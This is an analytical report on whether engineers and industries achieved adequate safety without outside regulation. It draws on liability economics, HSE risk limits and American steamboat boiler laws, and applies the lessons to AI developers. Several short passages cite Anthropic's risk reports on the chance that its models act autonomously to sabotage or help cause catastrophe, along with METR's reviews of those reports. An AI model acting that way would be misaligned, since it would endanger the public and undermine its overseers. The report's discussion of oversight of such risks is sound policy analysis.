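# Whether engineers and their industries ever reached adequate safety without outside regulation, and what that record predicts for AI developers

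## What counts as self-governance, external regulation and adequate safety

Self-governance means that the builders or operators of dangerous machines write, check and enforce their own safety rules, individually or through a body they control. Under external regulation, a public authority sets or adopts the requirements and can enforce them through inspections, penalties or refusing permission to operate. People have argued for about two centuries over which of the two a dangerous technology needs. Boiler owners, bridge designers and aircraft makers have all claimed that they understood their machines better than any official could and would keep them safe without external regulation.

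Developers of artificial intelligence now make a version of the same claim about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. They do much of the alignment testing themselves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports that its models can find misalignment at scale by studying real conversations for signs that an earlier reply failed the user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also rates the danger its models pose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated as "very low, but not fully negligible" the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that help bring about a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defended eight claims, including that the expected harm from misalignment the company already knows about is low.

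Developers can be confident in their own testing without opposing regulation. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for compulsory third-party testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* models this proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aircraft regulator. The historical question is therefore whether builders' own care was ever enough, and how anyone could tell, regardless of whether they liked regulation.

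Engineers and their industry are also different parties. Engineers share a training and a code of conduct, and can lose their professional standing for breaking that code. The industry is the firms that hire them, set their deadlines and own the machines. An engineer who thinks a joint is too weak can refuse to sign the drawing, but the employer usually decides whether the bridge opens. Good conduct in the profession is therefore weak evidence of good conduct in the industry. Professional bodies also have their own interests. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), a survey of the law-and-economics literature, reports strong evidence that licensing let lawyers, dentists and spectacle sellers earn more than open competition would have allowed, with less conclusive results for architects.

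This report counts two kinds of rule-making by firms as self-governance, because in both the people who create the risk also control the rules. A company may set rules for itself, as AI developers do in their safety frameworks. These are published policies that state which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. An industry may also act together, through an association that issues voluntary standards (written technical rules that no law requires anyone to follow). Ogus notes that lawyers normally use "self-regulation" only for the collective kind.

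### A ladder of outside pressure

Ogus classifies regulatory arrangements by how independent the rule-makers are of government and how much legal force their rules carry. Merging these two scales into one makes industries easier to compare.

| Rung | What public authorities do | What the builder keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | Nothing, before or after an accident | Everything; victims bear their own losses |
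| Liability only | Courts make the builder pay for harm after the event | All rules and all checking |
| Compulsory inquiry | Officials investigate accidents and publish the causes | All rules, and all checking before an accident |
| Threat of a law | Legislators signal that they will act if the record does not improve | Rules and checking, for as long as the legislators hold off |
| Private rules adopted into law | A regulator makes an industry-written standard compulsory | The drafting |
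| Licensing and inspection | An authority grants or refuses permission, inspects, and can close the works | Design and daily operation, within the licence |

The order is rough because a threat of law can accompany any of the other rungs. Historians easily miss this threat because it leaves no mark in the statute book, yet it may be much of what makes self-regulation effective. In the studies of advertising and commodity exchanges that Ogus reviews, self-regulating bodies acted aggressively against their own members only when they saw a danger that public agencies would step in. Ogus cautions that carrying out the threat is burdensome for the state, and an industry that knows this may not believe the threat. A state backstop, meaning a public authority able to step in when the self-governing body fails or a member defies it, is a standing form of the same threat.

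Even the most external forms of regulation give industry some role. Under management-based regulation, the state requires firms to plan and manage their own safety. Others have called this "enforced" or "mandated" self-regulation, and *Management-Based Regulation* gives mine safety and British railways as examples. Under delegated certification, a regulator lets the maker's own staff approve parts of a design on its behalf. British nuclear licensing was about as strict as any country's, yet industry nominees sat on the commission above the licensing body, though the law barred that commission from interfering in any particular licence.

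Almost no industry has kept itself safe without any outside pressure. In the apparent examples, injured people could sue or coroners held inquests into deaths. Both were true of British factory boilers, a favourite example of successful private inspection.

Whether industries reached adequate safety without outside regulation therefore depends on what counts as "external", and scholars disagree about that. In the widest definition Koop describes, regulation includes every mechanism of social control, even unintended ones and ones outside the state. By that definition insurers, newspapers and angry customers are all regulators, and no industry has ever governed itself. At the narrow end of Koop's range, the sociologist Philip Selznick defines regulation as "sustained and focused control exercised by a public agency", so an industry constrained only by lawsuits is unregulated. Scott, in *Regulating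 Everything*, makes a fair case for looking beyond agencies, because focusing on them exaggerates what they do.

For judging safety records, the most useful line between self-governance and external regulation falls between the threat of a law and the adoption of private rules into law. An official can act against an unsafe boiler before it bursts only once the rules are law. With the line there, some successes counted as self-governance will owe a lot to judges and legislators, and how much has to be established in each case. In the research Ogus cites, for example, local workplace health arrangements between employers and workers were effective when they were tied to national standards and everyone knew that somebody would enforce them.

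### Three yardsticks for adequate safety

Adequate safety is a level of harm that someone judges acceptable by a stated standard. Three standards are common. The first is whether the machine kills fewer people than it used to. The second is how it compares with a regulated equivalent, such as the same machine in a country that licenses it. The third is whether its risk stays within a fixed limit that no activity may exceed, whatever its history.

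The best-known numbers come from *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE wrote it after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor asked what level of nuclear risk people should have to bear. It based its limits on the risks people already put up with. The highest yearly risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000, so HSE made that the limit for workers. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced higher risks. For members of the public near a hazardous plant, HSE set the limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, and for new nuclear stations it adopted a benchmark of 1 in 100,000. At about 1 in a million, it would no longer expect anyone to spend money on reducing the risk further. HSE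 calls a risk between the limit and that floor "tolerable", which it treats as weaker than "acceptable". People live with a tolerable risk for the sake of a benefit, and the operator must keep reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable.

A hypothetical industry shows how much the results can vary with the yardstick used. It employs a constant 50,000 people and regulates itself, while the neighbouring country licenses and inspects the same machines.

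| Decade | Deaths a year | Yearly risk per worker | Yearly risk per worker next door |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| Second | 60 | about 1 in 830 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Third | 40 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 2,500 |

An honest advocate could use this record to argue either side, depending on the test. The industry does well on the trend, with deaths down by 60 per cent. It failed the fixed limit of 1 in 1,000 for two decades and now passes. It fails on comparison, since its workers die at twice the neighbouring rate, an extra 20 deaths a year. If the machines also kill four people a year among the 20,000 who live close by, that is 1 in 5,000, double HSE's limit for the public, and the industry fails the fixed test again.

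The trend is the weakest of the three, because most machines become safer as materials and knowledge improve, regardless of who writes the rules. The fixed limit is less strict than it looks. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a later statement of the same policy, puts the risk of death in British construction in 1999/2000 at 1 in 21,438. Construction could have been twenty times as deadly and still met the limit for workers. People also sometimes reject a risk that passes every numerical test. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain required adventure-activity centres to be licensed, although HSE's parent commission had pointed out that the historic risk of death was low.

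Comparison with a regulated equivalent addresses the question most directly, but it needs a real equivalent and enough accidents to count, so it doesn't work for rare catastrophes. HSE put the chance of a large radioactive release from a modern reactor well below 1 in 100,000 a year. It based that figure on a model of how parts and operators fail, because there was no long series of releases to count. A clean record could hardly have confirmed the figure. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, a hundred times HSE's figure, a hundred reactors would still have about a one in twenty chance of running for thirty years without a release.

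This difficulty is greater for AI developers. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Judged by the trend, that is a failure, though the company still considers the level low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company also admitted to being less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in the models' capabilities.

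### Four questions to ask of every case

Classifying a safety regime requires knowing who wrote the rules, who checked that the builders followed them, who could punish a breach, and what role the law played at the time. The first three powers can belong to separate bodies or to one, and critics of self-regulation object most when a single trade body makes the rules, interprets them and judges its own members. Who writes the rules matters in itself. The evidence review *Designing self- and co-regulation initiatives* credits firms that help design a scheme with bringing expertise and encouraging others to take part, but warns that standards may drop when the firms have too much control.

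Anthropic's August report is a good test case. Anthropic wrote the policy and carried out the assessment, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed parts of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or strike out any passage. It struck out nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR received extensive non-public data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact. METR accepted that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

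Independent inspection means examination by someone who is not the builder or operator and does not answer to them. A reviewer whose text the builder may veto meets the first condition, but it is doubtful that they meet the second. As for punishment, METR could publish its disagreement but could not fine the company or hold back a model. Some law did exist, since Amodei names transparency acts in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic had supported. The purpose of those acts is disclosure, and Amodei was asking for a power to refuse releases, which goes much further.

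### Two traps in reading the record

The harder problem is that nobody can observe what the same industry would have done under other rules. Suppose boiler explosions halve in the twenty years after owners set up an inspection association. Over the same years, steel may have improved, juries may have raised their awards, and a parliamentary committee may have begun to ask questions. The association will get credit for the whole decline, even if these other changes caused part of it.

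One way round the problem is to compare members of a voluntary scheme with similar firms outside it. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes this comparison for American chemical companies. Firms choose whether to join, and those with the worst records may be the most eager to, so a fair test compares how each group's record changes over time rather than only its level. If fear of a new law affects outsiders as well as members, the comparison will also miss the effect of that fear. And most schemes combine several devices (a code, some training, an audit, a threat in the background), which makes it hard to say which of them mattered.

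Supporters of regulation make the same mistake. Governments tend to legislate just after a disaster, when the accident count is unusually high, and such counts tend to fall on their own. Canoeing was bound to look safer in most years after 1993 than in 1993, with or without licences.

The other problem is selection bias. Public inquiries examine machines that failed, so anyone who reads only inquiries will conclude that engineers cannot check their own work. Suppose managers had overruled their engineers in four out of five disasters. If they had done so just as often on projects that never went wrong, overruling would not explain the disasters. Books about self-regulation often lean the other way, because historians seldom study schemes that collapsed within a few years. The examples that scholars like to give, among them medieval merchants, diamond dealers, a futures exchange and the nuclear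 power industry, are groups whose arrangements lasted long enough for someone to study them.

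## What economic theory predicts about builders who police themselves

Because the record is so selective, it helps to decide what pattern to expect before examining it. Economists have a simple model for this, much of it developed by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, in which a builder compares the cost of a precaution with the losses it would prevent. The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, so it estimates how much safety financial incentives alone would produce.

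### What a firm stands to lose

Suppose a firm spends x dollars a year on care, and its chance of an accident that year is p(x), which falls as x rises, but by less with each extra dollar. An accident does harm L to other people. The yearly cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)·L, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. At that level, the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that a firm that must pay L whenever it causes an accident faces the same sum, so it chooses the same x without an inspector.

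That result assumes the firm can pay the damages it owes. A firm with assets A cannot lose more than A, so it minimises x + p(x)·min(L, A). If A is smaller than L, the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages, and it spends too little on care. Shavell (1986) proved in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that care falls as assets fall, and that a firm with few enough assets takes no care.

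Suppose a safety device costs a firm $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident at its plant from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. An accident would do $100 million of harm, but the firm has only $10 million in assets to lose. The device lowers expected harm from $5 million a year to $1 million, so society gains $4 million for $1 million spent. The firm's own expected loss falls only from $500,000 to $100,000. Its managers could accept all these figures and still decline to spend $1 million to save $400,000. The firm would break even on the device only if it had $25 million to lose.

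The firm also has too strong an incentive to run the plant at all. Suppose the plant earns $3 million a year before any spending on safety or accidents. With the device, the plant gains society $1 million a year, and without it, the plant costs society $2 million a year. The owners skip the device and expect to keep $2.5 million a year.

A firm can have more at stake than its assets, because bankruptcy also destroys its future profits. If the owners value those profits at more than $15 million, they will fit the device after all. The chance of escaping a lawsuit weakens the incentive to take care. If a firm has the full $100 million but victims successfully sue after only one accident in five, it expects to pay $20 million per accident and also declines to fit the device. Shavell's remedy is to multiply damages to make up for the accidents that go unpunished. In this case the damages would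 be $500 million, which the firm can't pay, so its incentive doesn't change.

Most liability law uses a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks proper. A firm that fits the device owes nothing, so the stake it needs drops from $25 million to $20 million, which helps a little. But careful firms no longer pay for the accidents that still happen, so they have too little reason to limit how many plants they run.

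Self-governance has much better prospects when the likely victims are customers. If buyers can see how dangerous each firm's product is, they will pay up to $4 million a year more for the safer one, and the firm will fit the device without a court's involvement. But buyers can't see every danger. A ship's passengers, for example, can judge its speed but not the thickness of its boiler plate. If buyers know only the industry's average danger, a careful firm can't charge extra for its care, and in Shavell's model firms then take no care unless they are liable for harm.

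### What insurance adds

Insurance can restore or remove the firm's incentive to install the device, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the firm buys cover for the full $100 million, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected claims. If the insurer can tell whether the firm has installed the device, the premium is $5 million without it and $1 million with it. If the insurer can't tell, it charges $5 million either way.

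| Who is deciding | Yearly cost without device | Yearly cost with device | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $5m | $2m | Fit it |
| Firm with $10m, uninsured | $0.5m | $1.1m | Decline |
| Firm with $10m, insured, premium follows risk | $5m | $2m | Fit it |
| Firm with $10m, insured, flat premium | $5m | $6m | Decline |

In the last row, the firm loses its incentive because someone else now bears the cost of the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers usually counter it with a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays. This firm could pay a deductible of at most $10 million, which would restore only the old saving of $400,000.

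The table also shows why the firm won't buy full cover voluntarily. Going uninsured costs it $500,000 a year, while full cover costs at least $2 million, because nine-tenths of any premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that a law requiring firms to buy cover tends to help when insurers can observe how careful a firm is and may do harm when they can't. Even a flat premium has one good effect, since a plant that earns $3 million can't afford a $5 million premium and will close. The alternative, requiring a minimum level of assets, doesn't weaken firms' incentives to take care, but it shuts out some firms with few assets whose plants are worth having.

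So a great deal depends on what insurers can observe. Shavell's 1986 paper contrasts safety equipment, which an insurer can check cheaply, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which it may be unable to judge. As with reactors, a clean record proves little here, because even without the device the plant has a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without an accident, against 90 per cent with it. The insurer therefore has to inspect the plant to price the risk.

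In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) tries to set out when insurers will reduce harm despite moral hazard. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, so he has an interest in the answer, though he states that the company did not fund the research. He starts from a point that sceptics can accept. Insurance always weakens the motive for care to some extent, so it can reduce harm overall only where something else was already keeping care too low and the insurer is better able to correct it.

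A shortage of assets is one such cause, and Trout adds several more. Firms underinvest in safety research that rivals can copy, may expect a government rescue, and in young industries tend to be overconfident about disasters nobody has yet seen. Managers may also leave before an accident happens. One who skips the device and leaves after four years saves $4 million, with an 81 per cent chance that no accident happens in that time. A yearly premium that reflects the risk would put that later cost in the manager's own budget.

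Besides adjusting prices, insurers can inspect, write safety codes, pay for research and refuse cover. Trout thinks they need these other tools, and concedes that fair premiums alone would not correct a race for market share, because the competing firms would face the same trade-off as before. He therefore expects insurers to secure a minimum level of safety rather than raise it to the ideal level.

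His argument is mainly theoretical, and he doesn't try to measure the effects. He finds the most room for improvement in large, rare accidents that injure outsiders, but insurers have the fewest claims to learn from in these cases and usually exclude them for AI. He doubts that the market would produce suitable cover for AI developers by itself. Although he is sympathetic to private regulation, he favors a law requiring insurance for catastrophes, ideally through a mutual (an insurer that its policyholders own).

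### When lawsuits are enough

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four grounds for choosing between the two. The table lists the details of each, partly from his later survey.

| Ground | Points towards liability | Points towards regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Firms understand the risk and the cost of care better than officials do | Officials understand them better |
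| Ability to pay | The firm's assets cover the worst harm | The harm could exceed them |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims know who hurt them | The harm is invisible or hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so courts seldom have to act | Compliance is easy to check, or the harm is spread over millions of people |

Boiler explosions give reasons both to rely on lawsuits and to regulate. The owner is easy to identify and probably knows the boiler better than any official does, but the damage may exceed what the owner can pay. Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment, and leave the typical private injury mainly to the courts.

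Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) assumes that regulators know too little about each firm's risk and that firms sometimes escape paying for the harm they cause. Under those conditions, using liability and regulation together generally works best. A modest compulsory standard covers the firms that lawsuits can't reach, while liability gives richer firms a reason to go beyond it.

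### A good name held in common

Firms in the same industry may have another reason to be careful, because the public often can't tell them apart. After the leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the shares of other chemical companies also fell. Lenox describes an industry's reputation as a commons, like a shared fishery, that every firm benefits from and any firm can spoil.

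Suppose 21 firms each run the plant described above, and an accident at one costs each of the others $2 million in lost trade and new restrictions. One firm's device now saves that firm $400,000 and each of the other twenty $80,000, a total of $2 million. If all 21 fit the device, each pays $1 million and gains $2 million. A firm that skips its own device still gains $1.6 million from the others' devices and spends nothing, which leaves it $600,000 better off than if it had complied. This is free riding, and if every firm reasons the same way, no firm fits the device.

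A penalty of more than $600,000 a year would solve the problem, but trade associations have trouble imposing one. Lenox points out that antitrust law forbids collective boycotts and makes fines risky, and that a member facing punishment can leave. The penalty has to come from someone whose approval the firm needs, such as a lender or insurer that requires membership, or a regulator.

Small groups have an advantage here. In the example, nine firms are enough to make a scheme pay for its members, even if the other twelve benefit without joining. If one of the nine dropped out, the other eight would lose money by continuing, so each member has a reason to stay if it believes the others would then give up. In a large industry, nobody expects one departure to matter. Members of a small group can also watch each other more easily. A single rule will suit them all if their plants are alike, but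 a firm for which the device cost $3 million would never join.

Firms with the worst records may be the keenest to join a voluntary code, a problem economists call adverse selection. One reason is that following the same code as its rivals can help a firm show a court that it was not negligent, even if its record is below average. The dirtiest or most dangerous firms need that protection most, and once they have it, they have less reason to improve. Lenox and a colleague found signs of this in Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary programme.

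A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy, since only accidents that become public damage it. Lenox adds that a firm that publishes its record may attract more criticism than competitors that publish nothing. The desire to protect the industry's name therefore gives firms a reason to be safe only if outsiders can find out what happened.

### The case for leaving it to the builders

Officials would not necessarily do better. The engineers at each plant know whether it needs the device, but a regulator often doesn't. Suppose only one plant in five needs it, and the others already run at a 1 per cent risk for some unrelated reason. A rule that every plant must fit the device would cost $1 million per plant and prevent an average of $800,000 of harm per plant, which is worse than having no rule.

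Builders can also change their rules faster than legislatures can. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, normally reviews its standards at least every five years and can revise some at any time. A statute may lock in the technology that was familiar when it passed, so that a firm with a better idea has to wait for permission to use it. In a new industry, officials may have no suitable rules, while only the people building the machines understand how they fail.

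Inspection is also expensive. Shavell (2012) showed that the negligence rule has a built-in cost advantage over regulation, because a court examines a firm's conduct only after harm has occurred. If each plant had a 1 per cent yearly risk of causing harm, courts would examine about one plant in a hundred each year, and could examine each of those closely.

The argument about information is the best of these, and it seems to me very strong on how to choose a precaution. But knowing which precaution is right doesn't give a firm a reason to pay for it. The firm with $10 million at stake understood its plant perfectly and still declined the device. Management-based regulation can use a firm's knowledge without relying on its motives, as long as officials check that the firm follows its plan.

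Speed is also a drawback, because a firm that can tighten a rule in a week can loosen it just as quickly when a competitor gets ahead. Regulation can avoid much of the harm to innovation by setting a maximum risk and leaving the method open, at least where someone can measure the risk. Lawsuits don't always burden new ventures less than regulation does. Schwartzstein and Shleifer modelled courts and regulators that both make mistakes about precautions. They found that replacing lawsuits with regulation can be efficient when an activity is worth more to society than the harm from too little care. The lower cost of courts matters little if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

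### What the accident record should look like

If the model is roughly right, the histories of dangerous industries should show several patterns.

- Builders without outside pressure should do best where accidents mainly hurt themselves, or customers who can see the danger. They should do worst where accidents hurt strangers.
- Among firms using similar machines, those with few assets or poor prospects should have more accidents. Trout cites studies that link financial distress to less safe products and more workplace injuries, though a simple shortage of cash for maintenance could also explain them.
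- Insured machines should be safer where insurers inspect them and act on what they find. Where everyone pays the same premium and nobody inspects, they should be no safer, and possibly worse.
- Voluntary schemes that can't punish members should attract poor performers, and their members should improve no faster than outsiders. Small groups of similar firms with a costly penalty behind them should do better, and their efforts should slacken if the penalty stops being credible.
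- Making a voluntary standard compulsory should reduce accidents mainly among firms that had ignored it. If a well-enforced law changes nothing, either self-interest was already doing the job or the standard was a poor one.

If engineers put their professional duty to safety first, we would expect them to get the device fitted even when it loses their firm $600,000 a year and no insurer, court or rival gives the firm a reason to agree. Such cases would be the best evidence that builders can be trusted for reasons the model leaves out.

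## Accident rates on American steamboats before and after the laws of 1838 and 1852

Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries offer an early test of these predictions. Congress left boiler safety to the owners until 1838, when it passed a weak law, and it passed a much stronger one in 1852. Most of the people at risk were customers and crew, which should have favoured self-governance, though few passengers could judge whether a boiler was safe. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce counted 1,921 deaths in known American steamboat accidents, including 886 from exploding or collapsing boilers.

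### Why boilers burst at the dock

A western steamboat carried a row of long iron boilers, each with flues (tubes carrying hot gas from the fire) running through the water, which kept them from overheating. The pump that refilled the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, but crews kept the fires burning at landings to save time. The water level fell, the flues overheated and weakened, and the steam burst them. Passengers made this worse when they crowded to one side, tilting the boat and draining water from the higher boilers into the lower ones. Of 23 explosions on British steamers that the Senate committee tabulated, 19 happened during a stop or just as the engines restarted. A separate pump, nicknamed the "doctor", solved the problem by refilling the boilers while the boat stood still. It came into wide use in the years just before 1852.

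Rivermen knew that low water in a boiler was dangerous, but they didn't know why. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis, and the Treasury then paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. A team under the physicist Alexander Dallas Bache ran the tests between 1831 and 1836, and blew up boilers in a quarry as part of the work. They disproved the popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. They also showed that spraying water into very hot steam lowers the pressure, though many had thought it raised it. Finally, they found that a boiler can explode violently without any sudden rise in pressure.

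This knowledge spread slowly. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report. Four years after the experiments ended, the Senate committee still blamed explosions partly on spray flashing into steam, an idea close to one that Bache's team had refuted.

### Two readings of the record

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), by the historian John G. Burke, made steamboats a standard example of the failure of self-interest. In Burke's account, Americans at first believed that an owner's "enlightened self-interest" would protect the public. Mounting deaths and the advice of scientists gradually weakened that belief until Congress took control.

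The Senate committee had reasoned in much the same way. Opponents of regulation had told Congress that owners would never neglect safety at their own expense, and that engineers had their own lives at stake. The committee answered that owners worked through agents, who might judge their success by the dividends, and that engineers grew used to danger. It added that insurance reduced the owner's risk "without abating that of the public", an 1840 version of the moral hazard argument.

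*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) examined whether unregulated steamboats had been getting more dangerous. It divided improved counts of explosions and deaths on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860 by the estimated distance that passengers and crew travelled. Traffic grew from about 50 million person-miles a year to 2.8 billion, so total deaths could rise even while the risk per mile fell. Deaths per million person-miles fell from 1.15 in 1830 to 0.084 in 1851, before any effective law. The paper concluded that the system had been steadily improving from the start.

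But 1830 is a poor starting point, because it was by far the worst year in the series and its figures look wrong. The draft prints the same mileage for 1830 as for 1828, and 1830 is the only year whose rates don't convert back into whole numbers of explosions and deaths. The rate still fell sevenfold from its 1825 level of 0.60.

Converting the other years' rates back into counts gives a less tidy picture.

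| Period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 8 | 92 | 21 | 0.25 |
| 1839–45 | 9 | 64 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 1846–52 | 13 | 158 | 8 | 0.10 |
| 1853–60 | 6 | 72 | 2 | 0.03 |

Explosions per mile kept falling before 1852, though slowly after 1839. The death rate had stopped falling and was somewhat higher in the last seven years before the new law than in the seven before that, while the number of people killed each year more than doubled. Newspaper readers in 1852 read about deaths rather than rates per mile, so the public outcry Burke describes and the falling explosion rate the economists report can both be real.

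The boats may still not have been adequately safe by then. At the 1851 rate, a crewman who travelled 12,000 miles a year ran a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of dying in a boiler explosion, assuming that crew and passengers were equally exposed. Boiler explosions alone therefore put him at HSE's limit for workers.

### What changed after 1852

To separate the law from the trend, Langlois and colleagues fitted an equation to the logarithm of each yearly rate:

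log(rate) = a + b·(year) + c·log(fleet age) + d·log(crowding) + e·(law)

The last term equals 1 from 1853 onwards, when the new Act was in force, and 0 before. Its coefficient, e, therefore measures how far the rate fell below the level predicted from the year, the age of the boats and their crowding. Because the equation uses natural logarithms, a coefficient of −1.049 means the rate was multiplied by exp(−1.049), or about 0.35.

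| | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for the 1852 law | −1.049 | −1.755 |
| Estimated reduction | 65% | 83% |
| Approximate 95% range | 34% to 81% | 42% to 95% |
| Reduction in an alternative model for counts | 80% | 66% |

The ranges, calculated from the draft's t-statistics, are wide, but none includes zero. The plain series also shows a drop, with explosions per mile lower in every year from 1853 to 1860 than in any of the previous 28 years.

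The economists also projected the trend from before the law forward, to estimate what would have happened without it.

| Year | Actual explosions per million person-miles | Projected without the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 0.00218 | 0.00950 |
| 1860 | 0.00216 | 0.00373 |

The actual rate was 77 per cent below the projection in 1853 but only 42 per cent below it in 1860. The projection implies about 131 explosions over the eight years, but there were 47. Explosions since 1839 had typically killed about ten people each, so the difference is more than 800 lives.

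Officials at the time made bolder comparisons. In *Administration and "The Democracy"*, a legal history of the period, Mashaw (2008) quotes a claim that deaths fell from 1,571 in the five years before the Act to 315 in the five years after. The earlier figure came from newspapers, which by the late 1850s were reporting nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors. If we halve that figure to allow for the difference, deaths still fell by about 60 per cent while traffic was growing.

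### Why the first law achieved so little

The 1838 law never had a significant effect in the draft's regressions, and its provisions suggest why. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required a boiler inspection every six months. A federal judge appointed the inspector when an owner applied, and the owner paid him $5. The inspector only had to state whether he thought the boilers were sound, and the Act set no test or criteria for deciding.

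Inspectors competed for inspection fees, and owners whose boats passed through several districts could choose the most lenient inspector. The Senate committee learned of inspectors who issued certificates without going aboard, on the master's word that everything was in order. The inspectors were outsiders by law, but their income depended on pleasing the people they inspected.

The 1838 Act otherwise relied on the courts. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and a crew member whose carelessness killed someone could get ten years' hard labour. According to Mashaw, the government brought 18 prosecutions in the first decade and won nine, but six of the nine people convicted escaped all or part of their penalty. Injured passengers seldom sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. Insurers might also have put pressure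 on owners, but by 1842 they had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions.

One safety rule may have caused accidents. It required crews to open the safety valve at every stop to keep the pressure down. The Senate committee pointed out that opening the valve while the pump was idle drained the boiler faster and uncovered the flues.

Even so, "no effect" is a little too strong. Explosions per mile roughly halved between 1833–38 and 1839–45, and the committee itself thought the Act had helped "in some degree". Langlois and colleagues did not print the regression that included the 1838 law, so readers can't check how firmly it rules out a modest benefit. But Congress acted in a terrible year, when explosions killed 282 people on the western rivers, so the rate might have fallen somewhat even without the law.

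### What the second law added

The Act that the U.S. Congress passed in August 1852 replaced the inspector's opinion with a measurement. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and pressurize it to one and a half times its working pressure, which would reveal a hidden weakness before the boiler was full of steam. The working pressure of a new high-pressure boiler of standard size could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors could also put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach. Owners had to use stamped iron plate and provide enough feed water "at all times, whether such vessel is in motion or not". The feed water rule directly addressed explosions at the dock and in effect made something like the doctor pump compulsory.

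Under the 1852 law, inspectors drew a salary, and the fees they collected went to the Treasury. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the local ones. Local inspectors could refuse a boat its certificate, and could license engineers and pilots or suspend them. An owner could no longer escape an order for repairs by sailing to the next district. At the owners' urging, Congress dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. Accidents fell as inspection became much stronger, even though dropping that rule weakened one legal threat to owners.

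East-coast owners tended to oppose the legislation, but western owners wanted the government to pay for inspection and pushed for licensed engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing shifted training costs onto others and may have solved a problem that no owner could solve alone. A firm that insisted on qualified engineers would pay more than a rival that hired anyone, unless both were required to hire licensed engineers.

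The engineers wanted licences too. An engineers' association in Cincinnati had asked for training and licensing as early as 1844. After the 1852 Act passed, Cincinnati engineers proposed that their own societies' examinations should decide who got a licence, but the supervising inspectors refused. The engineers may well have cared about safety, but control over entry would also have let them limit competition for their jobs.

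Federal officials also made mistakes. The Treasury promoted the Evans safety guard, a device meant to warn of an overheated boiler, and had it fitted to hundreds of boats by 1855. Engineers hated it. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that the guard apparently worked badly and that inspectors quietly abandoned it by the early 1860s. If explosions still became less frequent, the pressure tests, feed-water rules and licences are more likely causes than the guard.

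### How much weight the figures can bear

The study is an unpublished first draft with 36 yearly observations, only eight of them from after the law took effect. Time, crowding and the age of the fleet tended to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The estimated effect of crowding is strongly positive in the main equation for explosions but slightly negative when the law is left out of that equation.

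The draft also contains an arithmetical error in its test for a structural break, which checks whether one equation can describe the years before and after the law equally well. The draft reports a statistic of 5.31, against a threshold of 2.71, but its formula has a misprinted sign. The standard formula gives about 3.9 from the same inputs. That is still above the threshold, but the test fits four coefficients to just nine later years, and it counts 1852 among them although the Act took effect in January 1853.

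David Denault compiled the data for his 1993 doctoral thesis. According to Bernhardt, Denault found there that the inspection service had not demonstrably reduced deaths and injuries, and he credited federal research on boiler strength instead. A year later, the draft with Denault's name on it found a large effect. The finding depends on how one models the trend.

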